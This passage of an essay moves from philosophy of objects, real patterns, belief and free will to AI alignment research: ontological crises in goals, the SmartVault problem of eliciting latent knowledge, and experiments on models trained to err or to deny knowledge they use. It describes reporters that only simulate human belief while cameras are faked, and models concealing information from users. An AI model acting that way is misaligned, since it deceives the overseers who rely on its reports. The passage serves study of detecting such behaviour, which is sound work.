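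A related argument is harder to answer. Suppose a carpenter is fixing a hammer head to its handle, and at some moment it is unclear whether the two parts make up a hammer. Then it is also unclear whether there are two things, the head and the handle, or three, counting the hammer. But the sentence "there are exactly three things" seems to contain no vague words, so it should be definitely true or definitely false. If so, things must make up a larger object either always or never.

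Sider concludes that any collection of things, however scattered, makes up a further thing. On this view tables exist, but so do "trout-turkeys", each consisting of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. One way to resist is to say that "thing" is vague, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it's hard to explain how it could be. Wallace's approach suggests another way. If talk of objects is only a way of putting the physics into words, a complete description of the carpenter's bench need not include a definite number of things.

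In Sider's ontology, every collection of particles makes up an object, so a trout-turkey, made of half a trout and half a turkey, exists just as a table does. He still needs to explain why people have a word for tables and none for trout-turkeys, and real patterns provide an explanation. Anyone who knows where one corner of a table is can work out where the others are, but knowing where the trout half is barely helps in locating the turkey half.

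### Why tables and not "trogs"

People could have grouped the world differently. Korman's encyclopedia entry imagines people who see a "trog", a single object consisting of a dog and a nearby tree trunk, where we see two objects. We don't see trogs because of how our brains work and what our communities taught us. This suggests an argument that aims to undermine the belief in tables without showing that it's false:

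1. Nothing connects how we believe the world to be divided into objects with how it is actually divided.
2. If so, it would be a coincidence if our beliefs about objects were correct.
3. If it would be a coincidence, we shouldn't believe that there are tables.
4. So we shouldn't believe that there are tables.

The best reply is to premise 1. Pushing one end of a table moves the other end too, but pushing the dog in a trog leaves the trunk where it is. A creature that keeps track of tables and dogs can therefore predict more than one that keeps track of trogs. This regularity would exist without observers, and it helps explain why evolution and culture favour our way of grouping things.

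Defenders of the argument answer that this explains only why it is useful to notice which atoms stick together, and that the usefulness doesn't depend on whether those atoms also make up a further object. So the reply succeeds only if being a table requires nothing more than the right kind of pattern. Sider's view avoids the argument in a different way, since if trogs exist as well as tables, people could hardly have gone wrong in either case.

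Another problem with the argument is that its supporters rely on the theory of evolution, which is itself about composite objects that persist over time. Jeffrey Bagwell points this out in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking* (2021). Supporters could restate the theory in terms of particles "arranged organismwise", but he thinks these arrangements would look very much like composite objects.

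Biology and culture may still have influenced which real patterns people notice. The philosopher John Hawthorne compared islands with "incars", cars that exist only while they are in a garage. Both depend on their surroundings, since on one view an island stops existing when water covers it. Knowing that a piece of land is an island helps us predict which animals can reach it. When an incar stops existing, we learn only that a car has left a garage, though a creature that cared intensely about garages might still want a word for incars.

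### Hoffman's desktop

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours perceptions that help creatures survive and reproduce, and that these are almost never accurate. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon lets a user open or delete a file, although the file isn't blue and has no position on the screen. On this view, tables, and even space and time, are icons. Useful icons can also mislead. Male Australian jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, apparently because looking for something shiny, dimpled and brown had been a good enough way to find females.

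Hoffman and his colleagues Justin Mark and Brian Marion tested the idea in 2010 with simulated creatures that competed for territories containing different amounts of a resource. "Truth" creatures perceived the amounts, while "interface" creatures perceived only a few categories, which the researchers had tuned to how much each territory was worth. If too much of the resource was as bad as too little, and perceiving extra detail took more energy, the interface creatures could drive the truth creatures to extinction.

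He and other colleagues later proved a theorem called "fitness beats truth", which they published in 2021. It compares two strategies that receive the same sensory signals. The "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world and chooses the option that would be best in that state. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. If a creature has N possible perceptions, the probability that fitness-only is strictly better is at least

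(N − 3) / (N − 1)

This probability is 50% with five possible perceptions and 98% with 101. It is an average over every possible assignment of payoffs to states of the world and every possible set of starting probabilities.

The theorem's result depends on defining the "truth" strategy as one that considers only the most probable state of the world. Suppose an animal has to choose between two bushes. Judging by smell, the left bush has a 40% chance of holding ripe berries, worth 10 units of food, a 30% chance of unripe ones and a 30% chance of rotten ones, both worth nothing. The right bush certainly holds nuts worth 6. The truth strategy treats the berries as ripe, because that is the most probable state, so it chooses the left bush and gets 4 units on average. The fitness-only strategy compares 4 with 6 and takes the nuts. An animal that kept track of all three probabilities would also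 take the nuts, and its picture of the world would be more accurate than the truth strategy's. The truth strategy loses because it discards information about uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't show that accurate perception is a disadvantage.

Averaging over all possible payoffs also gives most of the weight to worlds in which payoffs have no orderly relation to how things are. In those worlds, two nearly identical berries are as likely to differ in value as a berry and a rock. Real payoffs are more orderly, and they change with an animal's needs. The same pond matters differently to a thirsty animal, a hungry one and one being chased.

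The philosopher Manolo Martínez argues that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for creatures that react to single cues, and that creatures that have to combine several sources of information do best by first building a picture of objective facts. In simulations reported by Marlene Berke and colleagues in 2022, evolution favoured accurate perception when one fixed perceptual system had to serve many changing goals.

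Bagwell's problem arises here too, since what we know about evolution comes from perceiving organisms. Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract logic of variation and selection, and that his theorem is about perception and doesn't undermine mathematics. Even if he is right, the computer desktop is a poor model for the claim that tables are illusions, because dragging an icon to the bin deletes a file only if the icon corresponds to something in the machine. His results are more relevant to whether different minds would share a concept, since a creature with one need might use categories that no other creature would want. A network that has to predict everything in a video has less freedom in which categories it uses.

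### Levels in the map

Yudkowsky's reductionism can sound like another denial that tables exist. In *Reductionism* (2008), he describes arguing with a man who said he had been a Navy gunner. The man thought relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells because Newton's mechanics governs things at that speed. Yudkowsky replied that relativity is always more accurate, even if it is slower to use. He thinks a complete model of an airliner's quarks would likewise make better predictions than an engineer's model, although nothing in it would stand for a wing.

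He concludes that levels belong to our maps and not to the territory. The laws of physics contain no additional causes corresponding to wings or lift, but an engineer's mind represents them separately. He still accepts that airliners have wings. He says that the quark model would implicitly contain all the facts about wings, and that someone who studied it could work out where they were.

The physicist Sean Carroll defends a similar view in *Physicalist Anti-Reductionism*. He thinks a sensible reductionist holds that "objects are completely defined by the states of their components", which implies that they supervene on those components. He can imagine worlds where this fails because substances differ fundamentally instead of being different combinations of the same particles, but he doesn't think ours is one of them. In the comments, he describes every high-level theory as a useful repackaging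 of what happens at the lower level. In his 2016 book *The Big Picture*, he calls tables and choices real because they belong to a useful way of talking about the world.

Yudkowsky, Carroll and Dennett disagree mostly about wording. All three think the particles determine everything else and that nobody could manage without high-level descriptions. It's hard to think of an experiment whose result Yudkowsky and Dennett would predict differently. Dennett's patterns aren't additional causes beyond the particles, so Yudkowsky's denial doesn't apply to them. The engineer chooses to model wings, but whether an airliner's quarks allow a short description in terms of wings doesn't depend on her. One reader of Yudkowsky's post made nearly the same point, observing that something in the real world makes it practical to draw the map at all.

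Some substantive differences remain. Yudkowsky assumes that there is a most basic level, which Ladyman doesn't. Yudkowsky also thinks only the basic level has causes, while Dennett thinks that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of the right kind has found a causal power. Several of Yudkowsky's readers asked where minds fit in. If high-level things exist only in maps, and maps exist only in minds, a mind seems to exist only in a mind. Yudkowsky can avoid this circularity by treating minds as he treats wings, as implicit in the particles, but that brings his view even closer to Dennett's.

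Their agreement doesn't make the whole debate about tables verbal. Korman (2023), in *Why Care About What There Is?*, argues against the many philosophers who want to settle it by saying that tables exist but aren't fundamental. He argues that the arguments in the debate bear directly on which objects exist. If Merricks's argument were sound, it would rule out derivative tables as well as fundamental ones. Amie Thomasson, in *Ordinary Objects*, argues instead that all the arguments against such objects share a mistake.

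Arguments that tables don't exist may go wrong by assuming that the word "table" requires more than it does. If "table" applies whenever atoms are arranged tablewise, then anyone who accepts that atoms are arranged that way has already accepted tables. Eliminativists respond that the atoms must also make up an object. But "object" is an ordinary word too, and it may require just as little.

### Beliefs as a failed theory

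It is harder to defend the view that choices are real than the view that tables are, because choices depend on beliefs and desires, and some philosophers deny that those are real too. Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want "folk psychology". Paul Churchland regards it as a theory and thinks it is probably false.

In a 1981 paper, *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness, that it has hardly changed since ancient Greece, and that it doesn't fit with what neuroscientists are learning about the brain. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, but decided there was no such fluid once they had a better theory. Churchland expects them to conclude that there are no beliefs either.

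Churchland doesn't deny that folk psychology works. Dennett reports that he has called it "a marvelous intellectual achievement". But he thinks that saying what one believes is like casting a shadow of a solid object, because the sentence is one-dimensional and the brain state behind it has many more dimensions. On this view, a belief seems crisp because of the words used to state it, rather than because of anything crisp in the brain.

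A common objection is that Churchland refutes himself, since he appears to believe that there are no beliefs. He answers that the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. Someone who thought that life requires a vital spirit could use the same reasoning to argue that anyone who denied the spirit must be dead.

Dennett accepts much of Churchland's picture of the brain but not his forecast that neuroscience will replace the concept of belief. If someone throws a brick at a man's head, it's easy to predict that he will duck. It will always be impractical to make the same prediction by following photons from the brick to his eye and then signals from nerve to nerve. A full account of the neurons could in principle also explain the cases where folk psychology fails, but it might be hardly shorter than a list of every detail. To replace the concept of belief, neuroscientists would need to find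 a pattern that is much more accurate than folk psychology and still compact. Dennett offered to discuss odds with anyone who wanted to bet that they would.

He also rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the brain contains something like written sentences. A bird's wing works according to aerodynamic principles that aren't written anywhere in the bird. Similarly, selection can produce a creature that behaves in an orderly, rational way without storing the rules it follows. If Dennett is right, failing to find sentences in the brain wouldn't show that there are no beliefs.

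This defence has a drawback, because Jones and Brown can disagree about people as well as about dots. Dennett has them attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over many years, but they sometimes disagree, for instance about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. So even if beliefs are a real pattern, another mind could attribute different beliefs to the same person and predict her equally well.

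### One state, two futures

Suppose that beliefs are real. There is still an argument that nobody ever chooses anything:

1. The complete physical state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one future.
2. A person chooses only if more than one future is open to her.
3. So nobody ever chooses.

Premise 1 is determinism. It may be false, since physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics is deterministic. But its being false would do little to show that people make choices, because a random event among someone's atoms isn't something she decides.

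The philosopher Christian List accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument and replies that premise 2 is about a different level. Take the woman in the café, who has a free chair by the window and another by the door. In reality a vast number of arrangements of atoms fit that description, but suppose there are only six. A physical law fixes what follows from each:

| State of the atoms | Does she want light to read by? | What the law makes her do |
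|---|---|---|
| m1 | yes | sit by the window |
| m2 | yes | sit by the window |
| m3 | yes | sit by the door |
| m4 | no | sit by the window |
| m5 | no | sit by the door |
| m6 | no | sit by the door |

Every row has one outcome, so this small world is deterministic. But folk psychology groups m1, m2 and m3 into a single state, "she sees two free chairs and wants light to read by", instead of describing her by the states of her atoms. That state has two possible successors. In List's terms, the world is deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the level of agents. He considers the level of agents the relevant one, because choice is a psychological concept that physicists have no use for.

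The number of successors to wanting light depends on the law and on how we group the rows, not on what anyone knows. An observer who knew the whole table, and knew that the atoms were in state m1, could predict her choice of the chair by the window. That observer could still see that the rows for wanting light lead to both chairs, so the second successor doesn't come from our ignorance.

A high-level description can leave out detail and still allow only one future. In the Game of Life, "a lone glider with nothing near it" leaves out the state of every distant cell, but the glider's next step is the same in every arrangement that fits the description. Whether the same is true of people is an empirical question. List's reply would fail if psychologists found a description that mentioned only beliefs, desires and the like but still determined every decision.

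However, anyone could group m1 with a state in which it is about to rain, and that group would also have two successors. So List needs good theories of human behaviour to use his grouping, which requires Churchland to be wrong. Having two possible successors is also not enough for choice, because a tossed coin has them and doesn't choose anything. List therefore also requires that the person act on intentions and that the intentions control what she does.

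The table gives a simple example of that control. If the six states are equally likely, wanting light raises the chance that she sits by the window from one in three to two in three. Merricks's argument seems to threaten this, because her atoms already cause everything she does. An example from Dennett helps answer it. Suppose a restaurant in New York and another in Tokyo both put up a sign in English saying "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York. Changing its colour or lettering will make much less difference than changing its meaning, so anyone who wants to predict or control the crowd should think about what people will believe when they read it. List and Peter Menzies defended a similar idea, that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect.

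The ignorance objection is partly right. On this day the atoms were in one state, say m1, and m1 doesn't lead to her sitting in the chair by the door. "She could have sat by the door" is true if it means that people in her psychological state sometimes do, but false if it means that she could have done so with every atom in the world exactly as it was. List thinks people ordinarily mean something like the first sense. That is a claim about how people use the word "could", and a critic may reply that holding someone responsible requires the second sense.

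Much of the everyday notion of choice describes a real pattern. People consider options, respond to reasons, and would often have acted differently if their reasons had been different. But some people also think of a choice as uncaused but still controlled by the chooser. No grouping of the rows contains a choice of that kind. Each row has one outcome, and making some rows random would give the woman no more control over where she sat. Anyone who valued such choices valued something that doesn't exist.

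### The observer who computes everything

In another essay, *True Believers*, Dennett imagined Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the path of every particle, but have no concept of belief or desire. He argued that they would miss a perfectly objective pattern. When a stockbroker places an order to buy shares, for example, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his voice. But they wouldn't see that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market.

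Dennett also described a contest between a Martian and an ordinary person. They overhear a phone call in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and asks him to buy some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing after an enormous calculation. The person's prediction looks like magic to the Martian, which can't understand how the person made it with so little information.

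An eliminativist can reply that the Martian gets every prediction right, so it isn't missing any facts, only a shortcut it doesn't need. But some questions are about what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on Carroll's *Physicalist Anti-Reductionism* gives the example of a fox that eats a rabbit. Someone who calculated the particles' motions would predict that this rabbit will meet this fox and die, but someone who knew there were a lot of foxes in the area would also know that the rabbit probably wouldn't have lived long even if it had escaped.

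The Martian could answer such questions by calculating what would follow from other starting states, but it would have to decide which ones to try. To find out what the woman in the café would have done if she hadn't wanted light, it would need to pick out the arrangements of atoms in which she doesn't want light. Once it can do that, it has the concept of wanting, even if it uses another name for it. Dennett thought the Martian would have to apply such concepts to itself anyway. If it runs experiments to find out whether something is true, it can hardly avoid treating itself as having beliefs that can be wrong.

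A Martian that never asked such questions could do without the concept of belief, but the pattern would still be real. The Martian would lack the concept because it had unlimited computing power, which no actual learner has. *Reductionism* estimates that in 2008 all the world's computer memory couldn't have stored a quark-level model of a single airliner. Human brains and artificial networks both have to leave out almost all the detail, and it is an open question whether they keep the same things.

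## Diamonds: keeping a goal or a question fixed when the world model changes

If an AI system models different details of the world than people do, its model may contain nothing that matches the concepts people use to state their goals. Researchers have studied this difficulty with a deliberately simple goal, making diamond. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given vast computing power. He measured diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (sharing electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. The carbon in methane doesn't count, because its four neighbours are hydrogen atoms. An earlier version of the page required three carbon neighbours, which describes graphite, until a reader pointed out the mistake.

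Nobody wants a universe full of diamond, but the example is useful because diamond is simpler than human values. If nobody can write a program to pursue even this goal, then the complexity of human values isn't the only obstacle to giving a machine the right goal.

### A goal with nothing to count

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website that Yudkowsky started, imagines a programmer who knows about atoms but not about nuclei. In the program's model of the world, each atom is a token with a number for its kind, and 6 stands for carbon. Each token comes with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is then easy to write:

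- Find every token of type 6.
- Count it if its list contains exactly four tokens of type 6.
- Choose the action with the highest expected count.

Suppose experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei, and a new model that tracks protons, neutrons and electrons replaces the old one. The world contains as many diamonds as before, but the new model has no tokens of type 6. The count is zero for every possible future, so the goal no longer favours any action over another.

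Keeping the old model doesn't help. Arbital describes a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory input, but this variant can consider only universes made of unsplittable atoms. Its simplest explanation for the nuclear experiments is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. On that hypothesis, the diamonds we know are only data inside the computer. The agent would choose actions for their effect on diamonds outside the computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do.

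A program that could consider both kinds of universe would go wrong in the same way if it kept the old goal. Suppose it assigns a probability of 99.9999% to a universe of nuclei and 0.0001% to one of unsplittable atoms. Every action scores zero in the nuclear universe, so the program will pick whichever action makes the most diamond in the universe of unsplittable atoms, even though that universe almost certainly doesn't exist.

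Programmers today could define the goal in terms of protons, but protons are made of quarks, and physicists may yet find something more fundamental than quarks. Arbital also points out that the problem would probably arise long before any new physics, because a system might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A goal written for the old representation would then match nothing in the new one.

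### Proposed repairs

The goal could refer to pictures of diamonds, since the format of the webcam's output doesn't change with the model. But the program could then succeed by putting a screen in front of the webcam.

Common sense suggests a different repair. A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" but lists no formula for it. A formula would also have to settle cases the old goal didn't cover. Carbon-14, for example, forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but a programmer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have specified that. Such decisions matter more when the concept is "person". If we redefine people in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition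 will either include or exclude chimpanzees.

Arbital discusses several ways to make diamonds easier to find in a changing model:

- Allow only models written in a language that lists causes and categories explicitly. If the world favours a category of diamond, the best model should contain it, and programmers would know where to look. But the simplest model in that language might be one that simulates some quite different program, just as the atomic universe contained a computer simulating nuclear physics.
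- Search each new model for something that fits a description, such as units bonded to four similar units in a tetrahedral arrangement. But silicon crystals fit this description too, and making it more precise requires a good guess about how the model represents carbon.
- Show the system pictures of diamonds and define "diamond" as whatever caused them. But every picture has many causes, including the camera and the photographer.
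- Have the system ask its programmers when it is unsure. But it would first have to find the programmers, and its new model may not contain people either.

A realistic system would probably model the world at several levels at once, as people do. New physics could then replace the lowest level without changing the concept of diamond at a higher level. But when Arbital's page was written, nobody had proposed a formal account of how to assign probabilities in such a model, even for a computer with unlimited processing power.

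### De Blanc's translation between models

A formula for rebinding a goal already existed for very small models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal refers to states of a model it no longer thinks is accurate. In his models, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading. The possible actions and readings stay the same when the model changes, and only the hidden states differ.

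The old goal gives each old state a value. De Blanc therefore looks for a map, φ, from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain. For example, a new state might correspond to each of two old states with a probability of 50%, in which case its value is the average of theirs. He also looks for a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse.

Good maps allow each model to stand in for the other. Start with a state of the new model and translate it into the old one. Use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. It should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in bits is:

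D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/Q(i))

Here P is the model's own prediction and Q is the prediction obtained by translation. If the model gives a sensor reading a probability of one and the translation gives it one half, the divergence is 1 bit. If the translation gives it zero, the divergence is infinite.

Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and let A be the table of probabilities for sensor readings in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc chooses the two maps to minimise:

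Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(This follows his description in words. The printed formula has an extra factor in the terms for sensor readings, apparently by mistake.) The sum is small when the old and new models can each imitate the other.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result from ten runs was:

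| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The ends correspond because they produce the same distinctive readings. The new middle cell is two steps from both ends, and no cell in the old corridor is, so the map divides it between the two nearest equivalents. The old goal gave the right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0. The translated goal does the same in the new corridor, as most people would expect.

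De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. Another limitation comes from his sensible requirement that the map depend only on the structure of the models, not on how anyone has labelled their states. Suppose both models include the states "diamond in the vault" and "glass copy in the vault", which produce the same readings and respond identically to every action. A map that swaps them will score as well as the correct one, but it turns the goal of having a diamond into the goal of having a piece of glass. Quine's reinterpretation of "Tabitha" relied on the same freedom. A scratch test that only diamond survives would break the tie, provided the agent's model includes one.

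### When people change their model of the world

People also revise their models, but they rarely stop functioning when they do. Wei Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, compares people with a robot that collects spare change. A prankster replaces the robot's everyday model of the house with one based on particle physics. The robot's goal function is written for coins, so it produces an error when given particles, and the robot crashes.

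Dai thinks our values have a similar weakness. They refer to a model whose basic objects are oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and a physical description of a group of atoms doesn't include how much pain it is in. People avoid the robot's fate by keeping the everyday model and using physics only for particular problems. Dai considers this clever, because nobody has to decide exactly which patterns of particles amount to pain. But he doubts it would work in a future where one person might exist as a vast number of copies, or many people might merge into a single mind.

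In these cases, something valuable turns out not to be fundamental, but it could also turn out not to exist. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai disagrees that this crisis is severe, because the believer can keep much the same model of the world, made up of gods, people and matter, and set the number of gods to zero. One commenter replied that things that aren't real are far harder to deal with than things that aren't fundamental. This seems right about translating goals into a new world model. A goal about chairs can become a goal about particles arranged in a certain way, but if there is no God, no arrangement of particles is what the believer worshipped.

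Pärnpuu's student thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), treats goals of this kind separately, for example trying to find a sister one doesn't have. Such a goal has nothing to translate into. But Pärnpuu also describes a Christian who loses her faith and keeps helping the poor, now for the common good. Which of her goals survive depends on what else she cares about, so a formula that compared only her old and new models couldn't identify them. The same applies to anyone who valued choices that are uncaused but still under the chooser's control.

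Dai thinks there may be no good translation for human values at all. Many people dislike moral rules that seem arbitrary, but evolution put our everyday model of the world together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to carry our values over to physics. He thinks nihilism gets too little attention as a possible answer. How serious the problem is depends largely on how many high-level concepts are real patterns. If pain and persons are real patterns, a description of the world in terms of particles still contains what people care about, even if it is hard to find.

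### The diamond in the vault

A commenter on Arbital's page objected that nobody would try to specify a goal by pointing to parts of a hand-written model. The commenter argued that a system would learn from experience what people mean by "diamond" or "programmer", and could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. This is a fair objection to the program that counts tokens, but it leaves open what a system would learn from examples.

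*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines that question. Its diamond is in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and a vast number of devices for stopping thieves. A neural network called the predictor receives the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

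A plan can look good either because the diamond stays safe or because the plan interferes with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts a reassuring video after the interference, some of its internal activity presumably reflects the interference. Eliciting latent knowledge means extracting that information in terms people understand.

ARC first proposes adding a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label cases where they are certain of the answer, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match those labels. But two very different reporters could match those labels. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports where it is. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would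 believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | The diamond | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

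Neither reporter makes any errors on the first three rows, so training gives no reason to prefer one to the other. More examples of the same kinds wouldn't help. The reporters disagree only about the perfect fake, which is the case people most need to know about. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator will fit the training data better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

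### How a mismatch of ontologies makes this harder

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it would produce a bad reporter. One plausible failure, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method. To keep the situations simple, they usually assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing what depends on what.

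The builder could try to get better labels by having someone secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video, knowing what really happened. But a reporter could get these cases right by simulating a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that people don't understand.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, but learning to predict something may take much less computation than learning to explain it. The researchers compare a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does, which they think might take far more computation to train.

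People could instead adopt the predictor's own model and use it to label the cases. A mismatch of ontologies matters most here, because the most predictive model may contain no variables for diamonds or thieves. A person using it could then forecast every pixel of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

If labels can't separate the two reporters, the builder can add a penalty to the training that favors the direct translator. A penalty on complexity does this only when the translator is simpler than the human simulator. If the predictor's model records what is at each point in space, the translator is simpler, because it only has to search those points for the diamond, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But the translator must grow as the predictor's model becomes less like ours, while the simulator's size depends only on people.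 Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the simulator takes a million bits to specify, and that the translator takes 10,000 if the predictor's model is built from solid objects, 100,000 if it is built from molecules, and 10 million if it is built from quantum fields. The penalty would then select the translator in the first two cases and the simulator in the third.

Another idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is, while a human simulator seems to need the video itself. The breaker replies with a case in which a thief fakes the camera feed perfectly and only afterwards decides whether to steal anything. Once the feed is fake, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides, so the human simulator can answer before the translator can.

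In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a contest proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical videos. The diamond is safe in one situation and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, answers could also differ because of an irrelevant fact the video doesn't show, such as the temperature of a wire. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC later described an approach aimed at distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. A detector wouldn't need a full translation if it could do this by identifying that the predictor had reached its forecast in an unusual way.

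This doesn't show that a bad reporter is likely. Christiano and colleagues thought a neat mismatch was unlikely, where people think in terms of solid objects and a network models atoms. They worried more about networks whose internal workings don't resemble anything a person would call a concept. They didn't know whether mismatched ontologies made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Is there a boundary to find?

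Even a perfect translator needs to know what counts as a diamond in the vault. Someone might grind the diamond to dust and leave the dust on the pedestal. Some researchers have argued that no automatic method could learn from a finite set of easy cases how far to extend a concept. They suppose that a method has two guarantees:

1. It never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
2. It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people could already label.

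Every new "yes" from such a method is reliable, so we could add it to the labelled cases and run the method again. If each round produces another correct "yes" and nothing stops the process early, the method will eventually answer every case. A few thousand labels about ordinary diamonds would then fix the concept's entire boundary.

The researchers think this is too good to be true, because extending a concept to strange cases depends on what people care about. They imagine an operation that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. All its organs look healthy, but it will starve because its body can no longer use the molecules in food. If we ask only whether the dog is healthy after the operation, we don't want the answer to be "yes". But a mirror-imaged diamond is still a good diamond. They ask how a method could use labels that contain no information about values to learn to treat these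 two cases differently. They admit that they haven't proved the method impossible, or shown that the repeated rounds would cover every case.

Readers made two good replies. The first was that the true answer need not always be "yes" or "no". A reporter could call the dust ambiguous, and a planner could choose plans that leave an intact diamond in the vault. The second was that the argument changes subject. It begins with cases that have an objective answer, which excludes those that depend on our values. If it also includes those cases, it is no longer plausible to assume that a method could always find one more correct "yes".

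The researchers answered that recognising where to stop also requires knowing what people value. This answer is more convincing for "healthy" than for "diamond", because whether a dog counts as healthy depends partly on what its owner wants from it, while a diamond's crystal structure doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. Christiano and colleagues limited their problem to unambiguous cases, and a stolen diamond is clearly not in the vault, even if a convincing video appears to show it there.

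### Reading out what a network knows

Experiments on this problem have mostly used language models, which may have learned human concepts from their training text. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about choosing between the two reporters than about mismatched ontologies.

Early tests used "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt (*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, 2024). They fitted a probe to the models' internal activity on prompts without "Bob", then tested it on prompts with "Bob". The probe could recover the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), this worked to a significant extent even when the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. But the researchers had created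 the errors themselves, and the correct answer might be harder to recover from a model that went wrong for other reasons.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge in three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another came from a linear probe trained on the model's internal activity for other questions.

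They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, one question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus with the same model number as a BMW engine. Two correct and four incorrect candidate answers made eight pairs. Gemma ranked three of the eight correctly when answers were scored by its probability of generating them, and five when they were scored by its probability of replying "True". The probe ranked all eight correctly.

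Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best method based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that a network can hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. The practical gain was smaller, since using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

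This probe was trained on labels from a database of facts, an advantage that a reporter in the vault wouldn't have. A probe that had learned only what an average person believes would do badly on obscure buses, so the result counts against a simple human simulator. But it can't show whether the probe tracks the facts or what well-informed people write about them, because the two hardly ever differ in such a test.

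A model's hidden knowledge can sometimes be uncovered without looking inside the network. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective methods for uncovering these secrets involved writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue.

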